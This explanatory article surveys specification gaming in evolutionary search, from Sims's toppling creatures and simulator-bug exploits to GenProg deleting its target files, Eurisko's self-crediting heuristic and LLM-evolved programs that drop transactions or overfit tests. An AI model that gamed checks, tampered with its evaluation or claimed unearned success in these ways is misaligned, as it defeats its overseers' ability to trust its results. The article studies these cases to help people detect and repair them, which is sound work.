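# Specification gaming in artificial evolution, and whether stronger search produces more of it

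## What does it mean for evolution to game its specification?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions over many rounds, loosely modelled on animal breeding. Engineers have used such algorithms to design lenses, repair faulty programs and find walking gaits for robots, and biologists use them to study evolution on a computer. Engineers have to define a good solution in a form that a computer can score unaided, and the score may not match what they wanted. When a solution exploits that mismatch, it is usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its author intended.

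An evolutionary algorithm can game its specification without planning to cheat, because it has access only to the score, not to the intended goal. Researchers have reported cases since at least 1994, so gaming clearly happens. Whether stronger search makes it more common or more extreme is much less settled.

### How the algorithm works

Karl Sims's simulated creatures are among the best-known products of artificial evolution. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) describes how a computer tested each of several hundred creatures built from blocks at a task such as swimming, then used the genes of the most successful to produce the next generation.

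The search begins with a population of candidates, which the computer usually generates at random. Each candidate has a genotype, the data structure that encodes it. Sims's genotypes were graphs that described both a body and the network of simulated neurons driving its joints. During evaluation, the computer builds the creature from its genotype, runs it in a physics simulation for some seconds and gives it a score. Selection keeps the candidates with the higher scores as parents. Mutation makes random changes to a copy of a parent's genotype, such as altering the length of a limb, while recombination combines parts of two parents' genotypes. The offspring replace the candidates that selection dropped, and evaluation starts again. Each cycle is a generation, and a complete search from its own random start is a run.

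Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a version of Sims's system rebuilt on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. A run typically used 300 creatures and 50 to 100 generations, and took four to eight hours. The top fifth of each generation passed to the next unaltered. To fill each remaining place, the program drew two creatures and usually took the fitter as parent. It then copied that parent (40% of the time), crossed it with a second parent (30%) or grafted part of a second parent onto it (30%). Each new genotype received about two mutations.

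An evolutionary algorithm selects candidates by an automatic score, which it gets from the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot. An experimenter who wants a stable gait might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and breed from those that got furthest. Distance is a sensible stand-in for stability. The fitness function also depends on a simulator to compute the motion and code to measure it. All the code and equipment that turns a candidate into a score is called the evaluator. The algorithm never compares the candidate with what the experimenter had in mind; that happens only if a person watches the video afterwards.

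### The creatures that fell over

Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, describe his first attempt to evolve creatures that could travel over land. The simulated world had gravity and friction, and each creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or a snake-like way of moving, but they became tall and rigid and fell over when the simulation started. Some somersaulted as they fell, which prolonged their sideways motion.

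A rough calculation shows why falling over scored well. Suppose the velocity is the horizontal distance the centre of mass covers, divided by the ten seconds of the test. A stiff pole *h* metres tall that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by *h*/2 by the time it lies flat, so it scores *h*/20 metres per second. A pole one metre tall scores 0.05 and a pole ten metres tall scores 0.5. A mutation to a single dimension of a single block can double the height, which doubles the score. A walker needs joints, forces at those joints and some timing between them before it scores much, and a clumsy early walker that manages 0.1 metres per second loses to the ten-metre pole. A tall body starts the test with potential energy that Sims never meant to provide, and the fall converts it into motion.

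Sims kept the velocity formula but changed when scoring began. The simulator first let each body settle under gravity, with friction and muscle forces switched off, and counted motion only after its centre of mass had stopped sinking. Tall bodies were still allowed, but they now collapsed before the test and had no height left to convert into motion, so any further travel had to come from their joints.

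The score still contained no definition of walking. Some of the creatures that later scored well rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air, which few people would call a walk. Sims was content with this because he used "walking" to mean any locomotion on land.

### Loopholes, bugs and mere surprises

In the falling case, the software simulated gravity and friction correctly and reported the correct average velocity, but the fitness function had a gap. A loophole is a gap of this kind, which lets an unwanted solution score well even though the software works as written. A simulator bug is a fault in the simulated physics, the game or the scoring code that an evolved solution can use. Sims also encountered bugs, for example when an error in his collision code threw jumping creatures into the air. An exploit is a particular solution that games the specification through a loophole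 or a bug.

The distinction between bugs and loopholes matters for repairs because a programmer can fix a bug without rethinking the goal, whereas closing a loophole requires working out what the experimenter wanted and failed to specify. The two are more alike than they seem, though. Krakovna and colleagues argue that an exploited bug also reveals the designer's mistaken assumption that the simulated physics behaves like real physics, and that such assumptions are mostly details nobody thought of.

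Some cases can be classified as either specification gaming or a bug in the checking code. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model writes the changes to evolving programs, and each program must put 100 transactions into an order that finishes quickly. The checking code confirmed that the returned sequence was a permutation of the indices it contained, but not that all 100 were present, so a program could drop some transactions and finish sooner. Readers may disagree about whether the check had a bug or did exactly what its code specified, but the label matters little because dropping transactions is an exploit either way. In *AI Finds A Way*, a recent collection of such stories from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between gamed training signals and broken environment constraints, and admit that their categories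 overlap.

It is important to distinguish specification gaming from solutions that are merely unexpected. Lehman and colleagues report a case from a team that wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. The team used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour, to search for the fastest gait at every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait was possible with all six feet at zero, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This astonished the team, but it was not gaming, because the robot did walk without using its feet, as that combination required.

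Another case in the same collection looked far more like cheating. Babak Hodjat, testing a computing platform, evolved sets of rules for forwarding a selected input signal, and the winning sets seemed to have too few rules to do the job. He and his colleagues suspected an error in the fitness calculation, but when they ran the solution on every possible input, it passed every test. The rules relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them, so fewer were needed. The exhaustive test is better evidence than the first impression because it compared the solution with the intended goal.

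Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on what the experimenter wanted, not on what the experimenter expected, so the same solution can be gaming under one intention and a good answer under another. If Sims had asked how far a passive structure can travel on the energy of its own height, the tall poles would have been good answers. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with a robot flipping a Lego block it was supposed to stack at one end and Move 37, the unorthodox move that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, at the other. They concede that no objective method separates the two kinds of solution. They add that for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a score, exploiting a loophole is as good as any other way of raising it.

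Exploits are hard to count because someone must judge what qualifies, and a judge who decides after seeing the results can change the criteria. They can still be counted, because most cases in the literature are not borderline and an experimenter can write down the intended goal before the search begins.

### Budget, rate and severity

The strength of a search can be measured by its budget, the total effort, which is counted in evaluations unless another unit is named. The budget is population size times generations times runs, so 100 candidates, 500 generations and 10 runs require 500,000 evaluations. A single run of 1,000 candidates for 500 generations has the same budget, as do 100 runs of 100 candidates for 50 generations, but the searches differ. Long runs allow changes to build on one another, whereas many short runs give many independent starts. A run with Taylor and Massey's settings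 used at most 30,000 evaluations. Where a language model writes the mutations, the number of evaluations may measure effort poorly. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) instead counts tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes.

A larger search budget could produce more gaming in two ways. It could raise the exploit rate, which is the share of runs that contain an exploit, or it could raise severity, which is how far an exploit's score exceeds what it achieves on the intended goal. A low exploit rate can accompany high severity, as it does on the transaction benchmark. *Evolution or Illusion* reports forty runs of a search method named AdaEvolve. Two of them (5%) produced programs that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99, which is about as severe as the task permits. The best of these programs scored about four times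 as high as any earlier result. The best program from a rival method, OpenEvolve, had a milder exploit. It dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two workloads.

Runs are the better unit for the rate because candidates within a run are related. In the worst run on the same task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the 69 best distinct programs all used one exploit, which selection had spread until more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. Counting those candidates separately would measure how fast copies multiply, which is weak evidence of how often a search finds an exploit. The rate also differs from the total number of exploits, since doubling the number of runs doubles the expected total without changing the rate.

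Measuring the exploit rate or the severity also takes an audit. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had language models revise small programs for graphics processors over several rounds, keeping a revision only if it scored better in a fixed set of test settings. He then tried each final program in a setting withheld from selection. Of 53 runs that had improved on the starting program, 16 (30%) failed to carry the improvement over. When Gallego examined these, he found that eleven programs were tuned for the code path that the tests measured but had another path that was slow or wrong. Three were fitted to the statistics of the test data, and two were not exploits, because the hardware left no room for a gain in the new setting. The exploit rate is therefore 30% if every failure counts and about 21% if only the eleven do. Four more programs passed the withheld test only after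 the task description had revealed the withheld setting, and counting them raises the rate again. The audit also measured severity. One program ran at 8.14 times the original speed in the test settings but at 0.90 times in the withheld one.

### Why expect gaming at all

Most conceivable programs, bodies and circuits score badly on any fitness function, yet search readily finds exploits. The main reason, which Lehman and colleagues give, is that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted. Mutation is blind, so it reaches designs that are a few steps away, or that a large share of possible genotypes produce, sooner than designs that need several parts to fit together.

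When Taylor and Massey scored swimming creatures by distance travelled, selection often favoured ones that gave a single push at the start and drifted to a halt. Others began folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Such creatures beat nearly everything else in the early, mostly random generations. Repeated pushes would have scored higher, but in many runs the population had no easy mutational route from one push to many, so it got stuck. Giving more weight to speed late in the test helped somewhat, though populations still got stuck fairly often.

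Evolution also tends to find the easy solution in cases that no one would call gaming. In an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, wheeled robots evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution, steering by a delicate balance between two sensors, occupies a tiny part of the space of genotypes. Eccentric spinning also gets the robot to the light but occupies an extremely large part of that space, and many of the robots spun. The effect is not limited to evolution. Dharna and colleagues recount the case of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to play a Pokémon game with rewards for unfamiliar screens. It stayed in the first town beside animated water and flowers, because their constant flicker was a much easier source of reward than travelling to the next town.

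Ease of access explains why gaming occurs, but not whether the exploit rate should rise or fall as the search budget grows. If exploits are the easy solutions, a small search will already find them, and a longer one might get past them. Taylor and Massey's swimmers would have done so if there had been a route from one push to many. Krakovna and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one can't reach, leaving the weaker one closer to the intended outcome. A single task can contain both kinds of exploit.

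## Which loopholes and simulator bugs have evolved solutions exploited?

Most documented exploits, simple or intricate, were possible because the experimenter scored the wrong quantity, left a constraint unstated, put a predictable pattern into the test, or relied on faulty simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues collected most of the cases from the researchers who ran the experiments.

### Scoring the wrong quantity

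Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. The runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally they produced a tall, static tower that scored well. A uniform body's centre of gravity is halfway up, so a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm raises its centre of gravity to about 14.5 cm. A uniform tower taller than 29 cm gets a higher score without moving.

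Krcah then scored each creature by the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest. A static tower now earned nothing, since its bottom block never left the ground. To his surprise, some of the next creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times higher than before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. When he watched them, he saw that they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over rather than jumping. This raised the foot by roughly the pole's length, so a 70 cm pole is enough to score ten times as much as a 7 cm jump.

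The second score failed because it tracked a single block, chosen before the creature moved. Sims had scored his own jumpers by the height of their lowest part. If the program rechecks which part is lowest at each instant, it measures the head's height once the head drops below the foot, so raising the foot further earns nothing.

GenProg, a program repair system, evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

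A correct sorting program must output exactly the numbers it was given, in order. The tests checked only the order. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so it passed whatever the input was. The transaction benchmark's checking code had much the same gap. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind. A human programmer asked to fix a sorting routine would be unlikely to return one that discards the data, so there was little reason to test for that.

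### Leaving a constraint unstated

The 1990 International Lens Design Conference set participants a problem called the monochromatic quartet. According to Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN*, a support page from an optical software company, the task was to design the best lens with a focal length of 100 mm, an aperture of f/3 and a 15-degree field, using four elements of the same glass. The top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same design, which led to speculation that it was the best possible.

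Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, tackled a lens design problem that human designers had also attempted. They used an evolution strategy, an evolutionary algorithm that perturbs a vector of numbers with random noise and moves it towards the best-scoring perturbations, and combined it with the kind of local search that lens designers already used. Their best design focused light to a blur spot of 0.00167 mm, against 0.00218 mm for the best human entry, but it was 23 metres long, 230 times its focal length.

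Lehman and colleagues say of this case that one element was over 20 metres thick and that the evolved design beat the human designs by a factor of two. The thickness is about right, but the advantage is too large, since the two blur spots differ by 23%. A factor of almost two appears in the same group's work on a different lens.

Whether the 23-metre lens is an exploit is debatable. The contest set no limit on length, and the human designers weren't trying to make a lens that a factory could build either. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), which explains the reasoning behind one solution, concedes that the design may not be practical but adds that the problem did not require it to be. The 23-metre lens met the goal of getting the sharpest image the rules allowed, but anyone who wanted a lens for a camera would have had to add a maximum length.

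The other lens was evolved with all the obvious limits in place. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) used a real client's specification, which kept the whole system under 44 mm long and each element under 30 mm in diameter. Human experts had spent about 40 hours designing a lens for it. The evolved lens met the specification with a spot about half the size of theirs. Thibault and colleagues then simulated manufacturing 20 random copies of each design, with small errors in glass, thickness and alignment, all within normal tolerances. The errors enlarged the human lens's spot by 300% on average and the evolved lens's by 850%. If the human design starts with a spot of size 1 and the evolved one with 0.5, they end at 4 and 4.75, so the evolved lens loses its advantage.

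The fitness function had no term for sensitivity to manufacturing errors. An experienced designer would discard a fragile shape on sight, but Thibault and colleagues describe that judgement as partly subjective and hard to quantify. They proposed adding tolerances as a second objective. This exploit is much milder than a 23-metre lens but harder to notice, because the drawing shows a lens of ordinary size.

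Marc Schoenauer ran into a similar gap in expertise in geophysics. He and his colleagues wanted to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and they scored each candidate by a standard geological criterion based on how the waves align. The search found arrangements with very high scores, and the team was delighted until an expert looked at them. They were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which the expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept as a solution. The criterion had presumably worked well for geologists because they applied it to arrangements they already found plausible. An evolutionary algorithm draws candidates from all possible arrangements, and many absurd ones may also fit the echoes.

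### Regularities in the test

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying how neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Their simulated agents met a series of objects and received a reward for eating food or a punishment for eating poison. The experimenters randomly changed which objects were edible each generation, so agents could not inherit the answer and had to learn it during their lifetimes.

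Some evolved networks scored highly even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, including the information needed to tell food from poison. This made the experimenters suspicious, and they found that food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating after poison and abstaining after food. That rule is right for every object after the first when the order strictly alternates, but only half the time when the order is random and half the objects are food. The experimenters randomised the order, which solved the problem.

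Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for room in a computer. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster, so they copy themselves faster and become more common without a fitness function ranking them. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from speed, so he tried to stop replication rates from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

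Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. The test therefore recorded no replication, so the organisms passed, and they replicated quickly once back in the population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as in normal life. Organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart, yet replication rates continued to improve, though the problem was less serious. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. If a mutant performs a task with probability one half, it has an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passes, it can benefit from the extra speed for the rest of its life. The chance that the test catches ten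 such mutants in a row, each independently, is 1 in 1,024, so a population that keeps producing them will soon get one through.

Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the isolated test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The filter now measured replication rates in the same environment where he wanted to hold them constant.

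### Faulty physics

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the forces, works out how they change the motion of every object, and moves the objects. It doesn't calculate what happens between steps, so the error depends on how much changes in that interval. Fast movements may therefore be inaccurate even when slow ones are nearly right.

Sims first used the Euler method, the simplest way to advance a simulation by one time step. It assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their starting values throughout each step. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring should keep the same energy forever, but the Euler method multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second.

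With a one-millisecond step, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy over a second. If it bounces ten times a second, ω is ten times as large and the gain per step is a hundred times as large, about 0.4%. After one second, or 1,000 steps, the faster weight has about 51 times its initial energy.

Some of Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast. The simulator's numerical errors accumulated and gave them free energy, which let them swim unrealistically fast. Although the creatures were not springs, the calculation shows why fast twitching gave an advantage that slow paddling did not. Sims's later simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and shortened the time step when necessary.

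Sims's jumpers depended on the bug in the collision code. When the corners of two of a creature's own body parts touched in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air. His runs were typically as large as Taylor and Massey's. If his early runs were also that large, evolution found both bugs in at most a few tens of thousands of evaluations.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how fine a time step each robot needed, treating robots with many cells as less stable and giving them shorter steps. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which lengthened the step and made the physics less accurate. The bottom cells could then sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. When the simulator did detect the overlap, it pushed the cells upward to correct it. These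 pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

The extra energy appears when a cell sinks into the ground before the simulator detects the contact. As an invented example, suppose a one-gram cell falls at one metre per second, which gives it 0.0005 joules of kinetic energy, and the simulator treats the ground as a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the cell can sink at most 0.1 mm before the simulator detects the contact. A spring compressed by that much stores 0.000005 joules, 1% of the cell's kinetic energy. With a step of one millisecond, the cell can sink 1 mm, and the stored energy is 0.0005 joules, equal to its kinetic energy. No force opposed the cell as it sank, so it did no work to compress the spring, and the simulator created the stored energy from nothing. A step ten times as long can add up to a hundred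 times as much energy.

Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted how the time step was calculated.

Taylor and Massey found a related fault in a commercial physics engine. They used a time step of 0.05 seconds, which allows only two calculations per cycle for a movement that repeats ten times a second. Some creatures evolved forces and speeds too great for the engine to resolve, and the errors grew until their body parts flew off in random directions. A shorter step would have helped but would have slowed every evaluation. Instead, they counted the engine's warnings and stopped evaluating any creature that caused too many or had already exploded. After working with other engines, they concluded that all had similar weaknesses and that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably find them.

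The 2005 video game NERO lets players train teams of robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go round obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb straight up the walls. After the developers closed this loophole, the robots learned to walk round the walls.

### Patching and renewed exploitation

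Krcah, Sims and Ofria each fixed one exploit and then found another. This is expected, because selection favors the highest-scoring design within reach, which hides the others. Suppose that honest jumping scores 7 points and that mutation can reach three exploits worth 70, 30 and 10 points. The population converges on the 70-point exploit, so the experimenter sees only that one. Fixing it exposes the next, and honest jumping wins only after all three are fixed. An exploit worth 5 points may never need fixing, unless it is so easy to reach that the population settles on it early and gets stuck, as Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers did.

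Fixing one exploit can also create another. Under Krcah's original score, a pole gained nothing by turning over, because falling lowers the centre of gravity. Somersaulting improved a pole's score only after he had changed the scoring to stop the towers. Fixing the code, as Sims did with his collision bug, is less likely to create a new exploit because it doesn't change the score.

Patching a simulator does not always solve the problem. William Punch collaborated with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The search scored each arrangement by its energy in the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point in space, which scored extremely well. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search found very low energies by violating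 a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

Several of the other cases ended in a working solution. Sims's creatures later swam and crawled within the laws of physics, and Cheney's soft robots evolved gaits like an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop. GenProg had also found ways round other tests, for instance by deleting the files that held the right answers, but it produced properly repaired programs after its users changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours. Ellefsen and colleagues could return to their original question, and so could Ofria. Lehman and colleagues record no final fix for Krcah's jumpers or Schoenauer's rocks.

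In each successful repair, the experimenter could say exactly what was wrong, whether it was a fixed order of presentation, a missing condition in a test or an error in the code. Schoenauer and Thibault had a harder problem, because their scores did not include an expert's judgment of what a plausible rock formation or a sound lens looks like. This pattern fits the expectation that bugs are easier to repair than loopholes, but with so few cases it is only suggestive.

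Even repairs that work complicate the fitness measure. Taylor and Massey tried several ways of measuring how far a creature had moved, including the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least, so that unfolding in one direction would not count. They thought a careful enough definition could presumably catch every unwanted behaviour, but each added condition took them further from their aim of generating creatures from a brief, high-level description of what was wanted. Longer tests would not solve the problem either, because a creature might stop moving just after the evaluation ended.

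Reinforcement learning also produces exploits of body shape similar to the evolved ones, as David Ha reported in 2019. Dharna and colleagues describe models trained this way as exceptionally prone to gaming their objectives and breaking the constraints that developers impose.

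## What happens when a solution can overflow, crash or alter its own evaluation?

Krcah's poles had to somersault to score well, and Sims's swimmers had to twitch. In other cases the solution broke the scoring, so its score no longer depended on the task and a useless program could get full marks.

### Numbers the simulator could not handle

In 1997 Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving software to stop aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer slows the aircraft by applying pressure to the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes how a simulator scored the evolved programs. For every 10 metres of cable, a program read the length let out and the speed of the drum, then set the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. It had to stop aircraft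 of 4 to 25 tonnes within 335 metres. The force on the cable could not exceed 360,000 newtons, and further limits applied to the pilot and the aircraft's hook. The simulator added a penalty for each failure, so a perfect program scored zero.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created forces so large that the calculation overflowed and the simulator sometimes treated the result as zero. Zero force puts no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the programs got a perfect score for braking that no real aircraft would survive.

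A number overflows when it needs more digits than the computer has set aside for it. For example, a program might record force in units of 10 newtons and give each reading 16 binary digits, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Feldt's simulator did not store its numbers this way. In this example, the cable's limit of 360,000 newtons is 36,000 units. A force of 655,360 newtons is 65,536 units, which in binary is a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. The computer keeps only the last sixteen digits, so it stores zero. Any force from 655,360 to 1,015,360 newtons would appear to be within the limit.

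Feldt's own later account, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), is different. Feldt writes that the programs returned "not-a-number" at a crucial step. This is a special value in floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with a fractional part. A floating-point result that is too large becomes infinity instead of wrapping round to zero, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number. Not-a-number never counts as greater than 360,000, so code that adds a penalty when the force exceeds that limit adds nothing. As in the other account, the invalid result was scored as a perfect landing. Feldt's version fits the published experiment better, because the controllers in that experiment calculated in floating point.

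Feldt fixed the fault, checked the simulator for others and restarted the experiment. The published version had 80 runs, each with 1,000 programs and 200 generations, or 16 million evaluations in total. He then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of these 80 programs failed 392 landings, and the average was about 1,299 failures. The original search had found the exploit almost at once, whereas 16 million evaluations did not produce a controller that worked every time. The case shows that a search can find an extreme exploit quickly.

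The fault also threatened the purpose of the project. Feldt wanted many different controllers so that a majority vote could mask the errors of any one of them. Different programs may well fail on different landings, but if they all exploit the same fault, the vote cannot mask the resulting error. He called the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" for this reason.

William Punch's search exploited a similar weakness in a physical model by piling carbon atoms onto a single point. The physicists had presumably tested the model on arrangements of sensibly spaced atoms. A simplified model shows why piling them up could score so well. Each atom in a 60-atom buckyball bonds to three others, making 90 bonds in total. If all 60 atoms share one point and the model counts every pair as bonded, there are 1,770 bonds, almost twenty times as many. If the model also lets attraction grow indefinitely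 as two atoms approach, the energy has no lower limit.

The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught the case. Both questions were reasonable, because the model was sound only for the arrangements its makers had considered. Their patch ruled out only one of the arrangements they had not considered.

### Crashing the opponents

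In the same year, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entered an evolved neural network adapted from earlier work on the board game Othello. It won many games by immediately placing a piece extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

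The network could easily produce such moves because of how its output encoded a move. An infinite board has too many squares for each to have its own output, so the network had to produce coordinates. To cover a wide range of them, its designer used exponential output units, which turn a number *x* into about 2.718 to the power *x*. For example, an *x* of 1.1 gives a move three squares away, and an *x* of 10 gives a move about 22,000 squares away. Storing a board 22,000 squares on each side, at one byte per square, takes about 484 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

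With the exponential function, the network's output had to grow only ninefold to get from the near move to the far one, rather than more than 7,000-fold, and a few mutations might supply that increase. Because the game ended before skill mattered, the network didn't need to learn anything about five-in-a-row.

### Altering the evaluation

In one experiment with GenProg, the program repair system that returned empty lists, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected the programs, they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran. The scoring code did not handle missing files correctly, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

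Most exploits spread because the candidates that use them leave more offspring, but here one candidate changed the others' scores without passing anything on to them. Counting undeserved perfect scores would give an exploit rate close to 100% among candidates, although only one of them had deleted anything. The search also stopped working, because when every candidate has the same score, the algorithm is in effect picking parents at random.

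In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop programs from running indefinitely and holding up the search. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reaches the limit. These programs presumably received less than a perfect score, because a program that never finishes gives no answer, but they did defeat the purpose of the limit.

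GenProg is now an older method of program repair, and researchers have since tried many others. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider many of its design decisions less important than its demonstration that automatic repair could work on real programs.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976, produced an exploit that changed the record of what deserved credit. Eurisko searched for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. It modified its rules, tested the results and kept those that seemed useful, though it wasn't a standard evolutionary algorithm. Each rule had a Worth rating from 0 to 1,000.

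In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He could not see why it was so valuable until he monitored it carefully and realised that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives a slightly different version, in which the rule looked through the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and falsely entered itself as their creator.

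Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. When Eurisko followed it, that rule happened to be among the first it deleted.

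Eurisko also won a national war-game tournament in 1981 with a fleet that relied on loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat's goal was to win the tournament, so these designs, unlike H59, did what he wanted. Finding the fleet took long searches, and by 1983 Eurisko had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. H59 was one of the first heuristics and, like Feldt's controllers, did not need such long searches.

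### Bounded and unbounded scores

Some scores are bounded. Eurisko's Worth could not exceed 1,000, a repaired program could not pass more tests than there were, and no controller could beat Feldt's perfect score of zero. The energy of Punch's carbon atoms, however, may have had no limit. A points counter can also reach values far beyond normal play, like the one an evolved player ran up through a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert.

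Capping the score matters most when a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Suppose that 99 of 100 candidates score 1 and the other scores a million because of a numerical fault. The faulty one takes 99.99% of the places for parents, so nearly all the other candidates' genes disappear in one generation. If the experimenter caps the score at 10, it takes only about 9% of the places. This gives the experimenter only a little more time to notice the fault. If the faulty candidate's copies stay intact, their ratio to the other candidates still grows tenfold each generation, so they make up about half the population after two generations and 91% after three.

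Rank-based selection limits the effect of runaway values by using only the order of the scores. According to *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), the aircraft experiments used a form of it called tournament selection, in which the algorithm chooses each parent by drawing five candidates at random and taking the best. In a population of 1,000, a single exploit will win about five of the next 1,000 tournaments on average, whether it beats the others by a tiny margin or by a factor of a million.

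However, a candidate with the exploit wins every tournament it enters against candidates without it. If a share *p* of the population carries the exploit, the chance that at least one of the five candidates in a tournament carries it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which is also the exploit's expected share of the next parents. Starting from one candidate in 1,000, the share would rise to 0.5%, 2.5%, 12%, 47% and 96% over five generations if mutation and recombination left the exploit intact. In practice they would destroy some copies and slow its spread, but the calculation still fits Feldt's recollection that every program in the population was soon using the fault.

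Capping and ranking protect the search from a single enormous score but do not remove false perfect scores. A cap can also make an exploit harder to notice, because an impossibly low energy is an obvious warning, while a program that passes every test looks like a success. Lenat, for example, at first mistook a Worth of 999 for a great discovery. An experimenter who caps scores for selection can still record the uncapped values and inspect the strangest ones.

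The bound on scores also limits how much a larger search budget can increase severity. Once a useless solution has a perfect score, further search cannot raise that score, though it can still produce more copies of the solution. Without a bound, a longer search may keep finding larger false scores, at a rate that depends on how the highest score rises with the number of solutions scored.

### Preventing and containing the damage

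The simplest safeguard is a range check, which rejects impossible values before they affect the score. A rule that penalises any force above 360,000 newtons lets a not-a-number value through, but a rule that accepts only forces between zero and 360,000 rejects it. Neither rule catches a force that has wrapped round to zero, because zero is within the range.

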